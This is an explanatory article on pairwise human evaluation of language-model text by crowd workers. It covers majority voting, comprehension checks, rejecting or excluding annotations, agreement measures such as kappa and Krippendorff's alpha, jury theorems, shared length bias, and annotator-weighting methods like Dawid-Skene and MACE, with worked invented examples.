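# Pairwise evaluation of AI-generated text by crowd workers: majority votes, comprehension checks and rejected annotations

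## How crowd workers compare two texts

Pairwise human evaluation tests which of two language models writes better text. A person reads two outputs, one from each model, written from the same prompt, and picks the better one, either overall or on a named quality such as informativeness. Researchers often hire these people, usually called crowd workers, through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and pay them per task.

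One worker's choice between two texts is weak evidence, so researchers collect choices over many prompts, usually from several workers per prompt. They set aside work that looks careless, combine the rest and report how often each model won. The meaning of a result such as "B won 58% of comparisons" depends on several earlier decisions, which papers often leave out. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) surveyed conference papers from 2018 and found that only 55% gave the number of participants and only 12.5% described details such as the order in which annotators saw the texts.

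### From prompts to a win rate

In an invented study, a researcher wants to know which of two summarisers, A and B (language models that shorten a text), writes better news summaries. The researcher picks 100 news articles and runs both summarisers on each with the same instruction. Each article and its two summaries form one item. The choice of articles limits the result, since a win on news stories is no evidence about which summariser is better on legal contracts.

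The researcher then removes anything that could reveal where each summary came from and shows the two side by side, choosing at random which goes on the left. If A always sat on the left, a habit of favouring the left would look like a preference for A. This habit may be weak. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored up to four translations on one screen, in shuffled order, and the scores differed very little between positions. But randomising the order is easy, and crowd workers may be less patient than professional translators.

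The researcher then writes the questions, which is hard to do well. *Attributable and Scalable Opinion Summarization* (2023), a study of systems that condense user reviews, had crowd workers pick the summary that "includes useful information in a concise manner and avoids repetitions". This criterion combines several qualities, so a worker who finds one summary shorter and the other less repetitive has no correct way to answer. The invented study uses two plainer questions, each about a single quality, or dimension: which summary conveys more of the article's important content (informativeness), and which wastes fewer words (conciseness)? A third question is a comprehension check, which has a known answer and tests whether the worker read and understood the article.

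Platforms let researchers restrict a task to people with a good record. *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024), for example, used only Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rate above 95% and more than 5,000 approved tasks. The user-review study offered $0.30 for about a minute and a half of work, or $12 an hour. At that rate, with three minutes per article, the invented study pays $0.60 per response.

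Three workers judge each article, so the study collects 300 responses and pays $180 for them before platform fees. An annotation is one worker's answer to one question about one item. Each response contains two annotations and an answer to the check. No worker has to read all 100 articles. One worker submitted the following response for article 17, a local story about a swimming pool.

| Part of the response | Content |
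|---|---|
| Left summary (written by B) | Norvale's council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the public pool in September, because repairs would cost $2.1 million. The pool will reopen if the county pays half. More than 3,000 residents have signed a petition against the closure. |
| Right summary (written by A) | Norvale will close its public pool in September because the council cannot afford repairs. |
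| Which summary conveys more of the article's important content? | Left |
| Which summary wastes fewer words? | Right |
| According to the article, what did inspectors find in March? | Cracked filter pipes (correct) |
| What the researcher records | Informativeness: B. Conciseness: A. Check: passed. |

The worker saw only the labels "left" and "right", and the software converted the answers back to A and B. Neither summary mentions the pipes. This is deliberate, so that nobody can pass the check by reading the summaries and skipping the article.

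When the responses are in, the researcher checks them and combines the votes. The usual rule is majority vote, under which an item's label is the answer that more than half of its annotators gave. Three workers with two options always produce one. Suppose the informativeness votes come out like this:

| Votes for B on an article | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 30 |
| 2 of 3 | 28 |
| 1 of 3 | 19 |
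| 0 of 3 | 23 |

B wins the majority vote on 58 of 100 articles, a win rate of 58%. It also receives 165 of the 300 individual votes, a win rate of 55%. Both figures are correct, so researchers need to state which one they report. Some researchers give certain workers' votes more weight, which can produce a third figure. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), a study of answers that people and language models wrote from retrieved documents, estimated each worker's competence and gave more weight to the votes of more competent workers.

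### Refusing work and leaving it out

Some responses are unusable. On article 17, a second worker gave the same answers as the first, but a third chose A on both questions and failed the comprehension check, naming the petition instead of the pipes. The researcher now has two decisions to make, which are easy to confuse.

A researcher can reject a submission on the platform, exclude its annotations from the analysis, or do both. A worker whose submission is rejected may lose both the payment and some reputation. On Prolific, a researcher can approve and pay a submission, reject it (which also penalises the worker), or have it returned. Prolific advises researchers to approve the work of someone who made a real effort but produced poor data, and to exclude it from the analysis. According to Prolific's *Who should I reject*, skipped crucial questions and failed attention checks are valid grounds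 for rejection, and the platform removes people who collect too many rejections.

The entry requirements for the Mechanical Turk study above show how a worker can lose more than sixty cents from a rejection. A worker with twenty reviewed tasks and one rejection has an approval rate of exactly 95%, so a filter for rates above 95% excludes that worker. Raising the rate quickly is difficult because it requires completing more tasks, and fewer are now open to the worker.

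Whichever option the researcher chooses for the third worker, article 17 is one vote short. The researcher can fix this by getting a new annotation from another worker for each missing one. One failed check removed two annotations here, so the new worker answers both questions. In the study of answers from retrieved documents, the researchers rejected submissions that arrived too fast and had different workers judge the same pairs again. Replacing annotations costs money that a paper's totals may not show. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers note that they threw away data from low-quality workers, so the work required somewhat more human labeling than the reported number of labels suggests.

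### Why compare instead of scoring

Workers can also score texts one at a time instead of comparing two. Machine translation researchers started that way at WMT, an annual campaign they have run since 2006, in which research groups submit translation systems and people judge the results. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that the first two editions used five-point scales for adequacy (whether the meaning survived) and fluency. Annotators' scores had very different distributions, often skewed in opposite directions, and the organisers found no clear way to combine them.

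A strict judge and a lenient judge may score the same translation differently but can still agree on which of two translations is better. WMT introduced ranking in 2007. To save time, the organisers usually showed five translations at once, and one ranking of five yields ten pairwise comparisons. In 2012 and 2013 they also tried Mechanical Turk, but gave it up because it took too much effort to make sure workers did the job faithfully, and the workers agreed with each other even less than the researchers who had judged before.

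*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairwise comparisons to train a language model as well as to test it. Hired labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers measured a model's quality by its win rate, the share of its summaries that people preferred to a human-written reference. They hired the labelers through a freelancing site and two labeling companies, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback, which is much more supervision than most crowd workers get. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

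The practice then spread to language models in general. According to Zouhar and colleagues, comparison is now the dominant way to evaluate text outside machine translation. They give the example of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two models' answers. Machine translation has alternated between comparison and other methods. In *20 Years of WMT*, Koehn (2025) lists fluency and adequacy scales, ranking, scores out of 100 and error marking among the methods WMT has used, and notes a continuing struggle over annotator agreement. WMT (2026) planned to return to contrastive evaluation for its 2026 campaign. Zouhar and colleagues propose a hybrid method in which annotators see several translations together but score each one.

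The evidence that comparing two texts makes annotators agree more is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways, with three annotators on each. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only slightly higher when annotators chose between two translations than when they marked errors in one at a time, rising from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. It rose further, to 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German, when annotators saw both translations and marked the errors in each. The researchers deliberately picked systems of similar quality, which made the task hard, but people most need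 evaluation to work when the differences are small.

It is easier to show that comparing saves effort. Song and colleagues estimate that simply choosing the better text cost about a third less than marking errors. Zouhar and colleagues kept the scores and changed only the number of translations on the screen. Annotators took 55 seconds per passage when they saw two translations at a time and 78 seconds when they saw one. The average gap between two annotators' scores barely changed, from 20 points to 19. On this evidence, the best argument for comparing is that it is quick and needs little explanation.

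Pairwise comparison shows which text workers prefer, but not how good either text is. In the invented study, B could win 58% of comparisons whether both summarisers were excellent or both were dreadful.

### Ties, dimensions and repeated votes

The two texts in a pair are sometimes equally good, so the researcher has to decide whether to offer a tie option. Without one (a forced choice), a worker who sees no difference has to guess. If left and right positions are random, these guesses roughly cancel out, but they pull the win rate towards 50%, and nobody can tell afterwards how many votes were guesses. A tie option records indifference, but three workers can then give three different answers, which leaves no majority. The researcher also has to decide how to score ties. At WMT, as Bojar and colleagues describe, systems for a time got credit for ties, so a system whose output closely resembled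 that of others looked better than it should have.

Researchers disagree more about whether to ask one overall question or a separate question for each criterion. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend separate criteria because "overall quality" may be too abstract to measure directly. They also report the opposing argument that annotators' scores on different criteria often correlate so strongly that people may not be telling the criteria apart. With an overall question, each worker must decide how to weigh the criteria. The first worker on article 17 found B more informative and A more concise. Asked which summary was better overall, that worker would have had to weigh length against coverage, and researchers could not tell from the answer how they had done so. Length affected overall preferences in the Reddit study, where the trained models wrote longer summaries than the references. When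 the researchers controlled for length, the preference for their models fell by about five percentage points, though the larger model still won about 65% of the time.

Judging each dimension separately also multiplies the cost. In the study of answers from retrieved documents, five workers compared each of 1,352 pairs on seven dimensions, for a total of 47,320 judgements.

For the price of three workers on each of 100 articles, the researcher could have had one worker on each of 300. More articles would give a broader sample of news, but having several workers label each article makes the labels more reliable, provided that the workers' mistakes are independent. Repeated annotation is also the only way to measure how far workers agree. The 2019 fine-tuning study used a cheap compromise in which 5% of queries went to five labelers each, and agreement was estimated from a sample of those.

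### A protocol from 2026

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published unusually detailed annotation rules in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They needed human preferences for more than 5,000 research queries, each with two long reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. Their 16 annotators were not crowd workers, though the procedure would suit any annotator pool. All held at least a master's degree and had passed an interview, and before starting they had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs.

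An annotator sees the query and, below it, "Report 1" and "Report 2" in random order with all model names removed. The instructions are to read both reports in full, choose one, and give the main reason in at least one sentence. Annotators can't choose a tie because the team found in pilot studies that they used that option mostly on borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. Annotators answer one overall question, but the guidelines list four qualities to consider, in order of priority if they conflict: fit with the query, usefulness, completeness and coherence. When annotators follow this ranking, their choices partly reflect the researchers' priorities, so the result is not purely a measure of "human preference".

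Lv and colleagues have at least three annotators judge each pair and take the majority vote. They discard a pair that has no majority even after a fourth annotator. (Three forced choices between two texts always produce a majority, so it is unclear when this rule would apply, unless some votes were dropped.) One in twenty pairs in every batch is a gold question, which looks like any other pair but has a correct answer the researchers already know. Anyone who scores below 80% on these has to stop and retrain. The researchers also flag pairs judged in under three minutes, since they expect each to take ten to fifteen. When an audit turns up a bad label, they exclude it and have new annotators judge the pair, but they do not reject the original annotator's work, which is still paid in full.

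### Measuring agreement

How far the workers agreed is the first thing to ask about any set of votes. The simplest answer is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same answer. Suppose two workers both judged informativeness on all 100 articles:

| | Second worker chose A | Second worker chose B |
|---|---|---|
| First worker chose A | 40 | 20 |
| First worker chose B | 10 | 30 |

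They agree on 70 articles, so percent agreement is 70%. That sounds respectable until one considers that two people flipping coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each worker chose each option. The first worker chose A 60% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance both would choose A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of articles and B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. C is therefore 0.5, and κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means the two workers achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

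Kappa needs the same two people on every item, and crowd studies rarely have that. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, different ones on each item, and gaps in the data. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D / E

Alpha is 1 − D/E, where D is the share of pairs of votes on the same item that disagree, and E is the share expected if two votes were drawn at random from all the votes. This version applies to unordered categories with an equal number of votes per item. In the invented study, all three workers agreed on 53 articles and split two to one on the other 47. In a two-to-one split, two of the three pairs of workers disagree, so D = 0.47 × 2/3 = 0.313. Of the 300 votes, 165 went to B and 135 to A, so E = 2 × (165/300) × (135/299) = 0.497. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.313/0.497 = 0.37, while the percent agreement over all pairs of workers is 69%.

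An alpha of 0.37 is typical for this kind of work. Van der Lee and colleagues found that most of the agreement figures in their survey were between 0.3 and 0.5, and that only 12.5% of the papers with a human evaluation gave a figure. Lv and colleagues review a batch when its Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, is below 0.4. A low value can result from careless workers or from careful workers with different tastes, and the value alone is not enough to tell which.

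Chance-corrected agreement figures can also mislead. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preference at the right times. Two annotators checked whether 200 of its test pairs were properly controlled, but did not choose between two models' outputs. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so percent agreement was 99.5%, yet kappa was 0.

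The kappa of 0 is correct. The first annotator accepted 100% of pairs and the second 99.5%, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.995 = 0.995, exactly the agreement observed. Alpha is also 0 on these counts. On another question in the same exercise, whether a preference applied in a given situation, the annotators had a lower percent agreement of 99.25% but a kappa of 0.985, because both answers were common. Only one of the 400 answers about accepting pairs was "no", so there was little chance to see whether the two annotators would recognise the same bad pair.

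If model B is so much better than model A that nearly every worker picks B on nearly every article, kappa may again be close to 0 despite the clear result. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend reporting percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected figure, with a confidence interval for the latter. Raw counts are also useful because they can show when a low kappa is more informative than high percent agreement. When Lu and colleagues' two annotators judged whether 400 requests were natural and answerable, they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.01. One had objected to three requests and the other to six, with none in common.

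## What a majority vote can recover

Researchers pay for three votes on an item because they expect a majority of three to be right more often than one worker. Suppose that one of two summaries is more informative, and that each worker picks it with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All three workers are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, with the factor of 3 included because any one of the three could be the worker who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its probability of being right is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

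The same reasoning works for any odd number of workers n, each right with probability p:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k workers out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k workers are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority.

| Workers per item | Majority right, p = 0.7 | Majority right, p = 0.4 |
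|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 |

When each worker is right with probability p = 0.7, going from one worker to a majority vote of three raises accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and going from three to five adds another 5.3. At p = 0.4, a single worker is more accurate than any panel, because the workers who are wrong usually outvote those who are right.

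### Condorcet's conditions

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that a question has a correct answer, that voters err independently, and that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

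The question "Which summary do you prefer?" may have no correct answer, whereas "Which summary conveys more of the article's important content?" has something close to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that judgements of taste might express desires, or beliefs that no fact makes correct. A researcher can still define the correct answer as the one that most of the intended readers would choose. Then p is the share of readers who would choose it, which is above one half by definition. But the workers must then be a random sample of those readers, which people on Mechanical Turk rarely are. Even with a random sample, if 55% of readers prefer B's summary, a majority of three readers picks it only 57% of the time.

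It is hard to know p in a real study because the researcher usually doesn't know the right answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three deliberately different levels of quality, so they knew which of any two versions was meant to be better. Practising lawyers who compared two versions favoured that one 66.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three such lawyers would be right about 74% of the time.

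Agreement between workers gives a rougher estimate. If each is right with probability p, two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that pairs of annotators agreed 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. Solving for p gives either 0.67 or 0.33, because workers who are wrong 67% of the time agree as often as workers who are right 67% of the time. An agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether a study's workers are usually right or usually wrong.

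Some of the disagreement is randomness within one person. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Voting is good at averaging out this inconsistency. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that in text-labelling tasks, language models agreed more with the majority of human coders than with individual coders, by 0.08 on average on Krippendorff's alpha. That fits the idea that majority labels contain less noise, though it would also happen if the models and most of the humans shared a mistake.

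### Shared errors

Crowd workers' errors may not be independent, even though the workers never meet, because they read the same two texts. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* shows why this matters for juries. A misleading piece of evidence misleads many jurors at once, and adding jurors does not add evidence.

A preference for longer text works the same way. Suppose the longer of two summaries is more informative for 75 of 100 articles, and workers favour length without quite realising it. Each worker is right with probability 0.8 on those 75 articles and 0.4 on the other 25. The average is still 0.7, but the majority vote is right much less often than in the first example.

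| Workers per item | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared liking for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 80.3% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | 75% |

Adding workers helps at first because they outvote random mistakes on the 75 easy articles. Beyond eleven workers, adding more lowers accuracy because the extra workers also outvote the few who got the other 25 right. As the panel grows, the majority comes closer to picking the longer summary every time. If every worker always chose the longer summary, a panel of any size, even a single worker, would be right on exactly 75 articles.

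*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as a panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below one half. This share is 25% in the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the jury theorem in which larger groups keep improving but never become infallible. This version requires voters' accuracy to be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4, 0.7 at least as often as 0.3, and so on. The example does not meet this condition, which is why its figures rise and then fall.

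Even a mild correlation uses up most of the benefit of a large panel. If γ is the correlation between voters, n of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters, in the sense that their vote share fluctuates as much as that of a panel of that smaller size. With γ = 0.1, three workers are worth 2.5, five are worth 3.6, and a thousand are worth about ten. A steady vote share can of course be steady on the wrong side.

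The evidence is mixed on how strongly people prefer longer text. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical cases, the winning answers were systematically longer, and answers that did well in comparisons tended to do worse on clinical safety criteria. In the human preference data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. A preference for length is also hard to separate from a preference for quality, because workers with either preference choose the same text whenever the longer one is also better.

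Panels of AI judges (language models that make the comparison in place of people) have the same problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that a majority vote of eight models matched human answers less well than one model trained on human preferences. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) scored twelve judges on how well they predicted human choices, with 100 as a perfect score. The best single judge scored 49.4, a majority vote of the top five 48.9, and a vote of all twelve 45.7. Shared errors may explain why the top five gained nothing from voting. The vote of all twelve probably did worse because several of the added judges were much weaker, and Condorcet's result that larger groups do better assumes equally able voters.

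### How voting widens a lead

If there is no correct answer and every worker prefers A with probability 0.6 on every item, A wins 60% of individual votes. By the same formula as before, it wins 64.8% of three-person majorities, 68.3% of five-person majorities and about 75% of eleven-person majorities. A's lead grows from 20 percentage points to 30, 37 and 51, even though neither model has changed.

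A majority vote among three workers multiplies a small lead by about 1.5, and a vote among five multiplies it by about 1.9. For larger panels, the factor grows roughly with the square root of the number of workers. A win rate over majority labels therefore depends partly on panel size, so win rates from papers with different panel sizes can't be compared directly.

The inflation comes from workers disagreeing about the same item. If workers agreed on every item and A won 60 of 100, the win rate would be 60% for any panel size. Voting can also reverse a result. Suppose three workers judge 100 items. All three choose B on 40 items, and on the other 60, two choose A and one chooses B. B receives 180 of the 300 votes, or 60%, but wins only 40% of the items. The percentages differ because the vote share estimates how often a worker picks B, while the majority win rate estimates how often B is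 the more popular choice for an item.

The inflation also affects models trained on the labels. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analysed this effect in *How many labelers do you have?*, for data with several labels per example. A classifier fitted to all the individual labels learns, under ideal conditions, how likely a single person is to give each answer, whereas one fitted to majority labels learns roughly how likely a majority is to give it, and so exaggerates certainty. The exaggeration grows with the square root of the number of labelers.

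Cheng and colleagues also found that majority labels are more robust when a classifier's model of the labelling process is wrong. When the model is correct, the classifier learns faster from individual labels, which contain more information. Cheng and colleagues recommend publishing the individual labels, since anyone can combine them later but nobody can recover them from a majority.

### Ties and even-sized panels

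Adding a fourth worker does not make the majority vote more accurate. With p = 0.7 and a coin flip to settle two-two splits, four workers are right with probability 0.784, the same as three. The new vote either leaves the winner unchanged or turns a two-one result into a tie, and on average the coin flips lose as many correct answers as they gain. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in real annotation data, the accuracy of majority voting levelled off or fell when the number of annotators went from odd to even.

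A coin flip at least treats both options equally. Some software does not. The protocol in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) resolves ties "lexicographically", meaning in alphabetical order. Its validation used eleven language models, so exact ties would have been fairly rare. In a study with four workers per item and labels "A" and "B", the same rule would be a disaster. If the two models were equally good, 37.5% of items would end in a two-two split, and all of these would go to A. A would win 68.75% of items for no reason except its name. (If the software breaks ties between the labels "left" and "right", and the researcher has randomised the positions, the unfairness falls on both models alike.)

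When workers can choose a tie themselves, the number of ties depends heavily on the question. Mikhailov and colleagues had annotators choose A, B or a tie on five dimensions. Ties made up 13.8% of judgements of overall quality, 42.7% for relevance and 72.4% for truthfulness, so a study of truthfulness has to say what it did with them. One common rule counts a tie as half a win for each side. The report on *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, uses this formula:

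win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Suppose most truthfulness judgements were ties and model A won two thirds of the rest. A's win rate is 66.7% if we leave out the ties and 54.6% if we count each as half a win. The lower figure describes the whole set of outputs better, because it includes the cases where annotators saw no difference.

Researchers can also create ties deliberately by requiring more than a simple majority. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% for panels of AI judges, with any comparison below the threshold recorded as a draw. The alternative is to count every vote separately, so that 80% support for one side gives it a net lead of 60 percentage points (80 minus 20). In the invented study of 100 news articles, all three workers chose B on 30 articles and A on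 23. Requiring unanimity would give B a win rate of 53.5% if draws count as half, or 56.6% if they are left out. B's win rate was 55% when the same 300 votes were counted separately and 58% by simple majority. B is ahead under every rule, but researchers who chose a rule after seeing the results could also choose the size of B's lead.

### Weighting the workers

A majority vote counts every worker's vote equally, which wastes information when some workers are more accurate than others. If one worker is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. Relying on the first worker alone would be more accurate, but the researcher doesn't know how often each worker is right.

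Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They worked on patient records, where different observers may record the same fact differently. Their method estimates how accurate each person is, treating the current labels as correct, and then works out new labels, giving more weight to the people who now look accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

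Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, give the simplest version, in which each worker has a single accuracy. The following invented example uses firm labels instead of the probabilities that the real method uses. Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eli judge the same ten articles. Ana and Ben each match the majority on nine, and the other three each match it on six. Ana and Ben differ from the majority only on the tenth article, where they choose B and the others choose A.

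A wins the tenth article three to two by majority vote, but weighting the votes by each worker's accuracy favours B. Ana's estimated accuracy is 0.9, so she is nine times as likely to vote for B if B is better than if A is better. Ben's vote carries the same weight, and together they favour B by 9 × 9 = 81 to 1. Cleo, Dev and Eli each have an accuracy of 0.6, so each vote favours A by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1, and together they favour A by 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1. If the two summaries started out equally likely to be better, the odds for B are 81/3.375 = 24 to 1, a probability of 96%.

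The label changes to B. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) presents the same calculation in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a weighted vote. Ana and Ben get 2.20 votes each, for a total of 4.39, and the other three get 0.41 each, for a total of 1.22.

In the next round Ana and Ben match all ten labels and the others match five, which is no better than guessing, so Ana and Ben now decide every label. The method can also get stuck if it estimates a worker's accuracy as exactly 1, because no number of opposing votes could then outweigh that worker. Gao and Zhou therefore keep the estimates slightly away from 0 and 1. The real method usually moves less abruptly but follows the same logic, which is a worry because Ana and Ben may just share a taste rather than being the two careful workers on the panel.

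The full model of Dawid and Skene gives each worker a table of error rates, which allows for a worker who is good at spotting when A is better but bad at spotting when B is. The table needs two numbers per worker when there are two options and six when a tie is allowed. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns in the data as workers' real habits. This is a serious problem for crowd studies, where a worker may have judged only three articles.

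### Answering or guessing

Hovy and colleagues designed MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) for data in which some workers click through without reading. It assumes that on each item a worker either gives the correct answer or guesses. A guess follows the worker's habit, such as usually clicking the left-hand option, regardless of the correct answer. MACE estimates how often each worker guesses and what their habit is.

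A worker might answer properly on 60% of items and guess on the other 40%, choosing left for 80% of the guesses. When the left summary is better, this worker says "left" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. When the right summary is better, the worker says "left" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A "left" vote is therefore about 2.9 times as likely when the left summary is better (0.92 against 0.32). A "right" vote is 8.5 times as likely when the right summary is better (0.68 against 0.08), so it is stronger evidence, because it goes against the worker's habit. Votes from a worker who guesses on every item give no evidence about which summary is better.

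If the researcher in a pairwise study converts "left" and "right" into model names before running MACE, a worker who always clicks left looks like one who chooses at random, because the models' positions were randomized.

MACE uses the same alternating procedure as Dawid and Skene's model. The result can depend on the starting point, so Hovy and colleagues ran it from 100 random starts and kept the result that fitted the data best. In tests on three language tasks with known answers, a version of MACE that assumes most people either try properly or don't try at all produced trust scores that correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or more. The simplest alternative, how often a worker agreed with everyone else, correlated at 0.73 to 0.81.

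Better knowledge of the workers does not always produce better labels. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of crowd annotations and checked the labels against reference answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Which event came first? | 94% | 94% | 94% |
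| Which meaning does a word have? | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| What does a phrase refer to? (an online game) | 88% | 94% | 93% |

The largest gain came in the online game, where a few good players and many poor ones had supplied the labels. One player, a self-confessed spammer, gave the same answer almost regardless of the phrase, and both methods learned to ignore those answers. The gain is small when nearly everyone is competent. The protocol in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* uses a simple majority partly for this reason, and partly because a simple vote needs no fitting and so cannot overfit.

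Gao and Zhou worked out one case where Dawid and Skene's method beats majority vote and one where it does worse. In the first, a few workers are perfect experts and the rest guess at random. Majority vote can do little better than guessing, while the method finds the experts. In the second, there are two kinds of item, one common and one rare, and half the workers are good at each. Because most items are common, the method gives most of the weight to workers who are good at those, even on the rare items, where they are only guessing. Majority vote still gets the rare items right if the panel is large enough. A set of news articles with a handful of technical reports could easily produce the same pattern.

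### When most workers are wrong, or just different

Weighting assumes that each worker behaves consistently and that, given the true label, workers err independently, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states for Dawid and Skene's model. Both assumptions fail when workers share a preference for longer text. Suppose four workers always choose the longer summary, a fifth always chooses the more informative one, and the longer summary is more informative for 75 articles out of 100. The majority label is then always the longer summary. Measured against these labels, the four biased workers appear 100% accurate and the careful one 75%, when their true accuracies are 75% and 100%, and further rounds of weighting reinforce the error.

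In the simplest version of Dawid and Skene's model, the votes alone cannot show whether the labels are right or all reversed, because swapping every label and changing every accuracy from p to 1 − p would fit the votes exactly as well. Gao and Zhou choose between the two by assuming that the average worker beats chance, which is reasonable but is the point in doubt. Paun and colleagues used about five known answers per category to decide which way round the labels went. This check can detect a crowd that is wrong about nearly everything, but it is less likely to detect one that is wrong about a quarter of the items unless the researcher deliberately includes questions with known answers in which the shorter text is better.

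MACE is no safer than a majority vote when workers share a mistake, because it has no category for a worker who reads both texts attentively and still makes the same mistake as everyone else. In simulations by Hovy and colleagues, MACE needed fewer good workers than majority vote did to find the right answers, but the simulated bad workers were careless, either choosing at random or always picking the first option.

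MACE also has no category for a worker who reads attentively but wants something different. Suppose seven workers out of ten like a summary to be short, three like it to explain the background, and these tastes conflict on 80% of articles. The three then match the majority label only 20% of the time, so MACE estimates that they are mostly guessing and gives their votes almost no weight. Dawid and Skene's model counts their votes against the summaries they like, because at an accuracy of 0.2, a vote for A is treated as 4 to 1 evidence for B. This is reasonable if a worker has misread the instructions and swapped the buttons, but not if the worker has a minority taste. Some disagreement in crowd data does reflect such differences in taste.

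Some researchers remove low-scoring annotators instead of giving their votes less weight. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, asked crowd workers to judge how long the writers of social media posts would stay in a city. For each batch, they deleted all the work of the person with the lowest MACE score, recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The average alpha ended up at 0.68. Hovy and colleagues had warned against this sort of pruning when they introduced MACE, because deleting the worst outlier always raises agreement and there is no natural place to stop until only one annotator remains. Since the researchers deleted people until alpha reached 0.6, the average of 0.68 is not independent evidence that the labels are reliable.

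## From individual votes to a ranking of models

In the invented study, B won the majority vote on 58 of 100 news articles. A different 100 articles would probably have given a different figure, so the researcher needs to know how far 58% may be from the win rate over all the news articles that could have come up. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(w × (1 − w) / n)

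Here w is the win rate and n is the number of independent items. For B the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of B's 58% win rate, from 48% to 68%. Intervals built this way contain the true win rate in about 95% of studies. This one includes 50%, so the two summarisers may be equally good, or A may be slightly better.

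### Three votes on one article

B also received 165 of the 300 individual votes, or 55%. With n = 300, the formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from 49% to 61%. That interval is too narrow because the votes are not independent. The three workers on each article read the same two summaries, and if they always agreed, the study would have only 100 independent observations.

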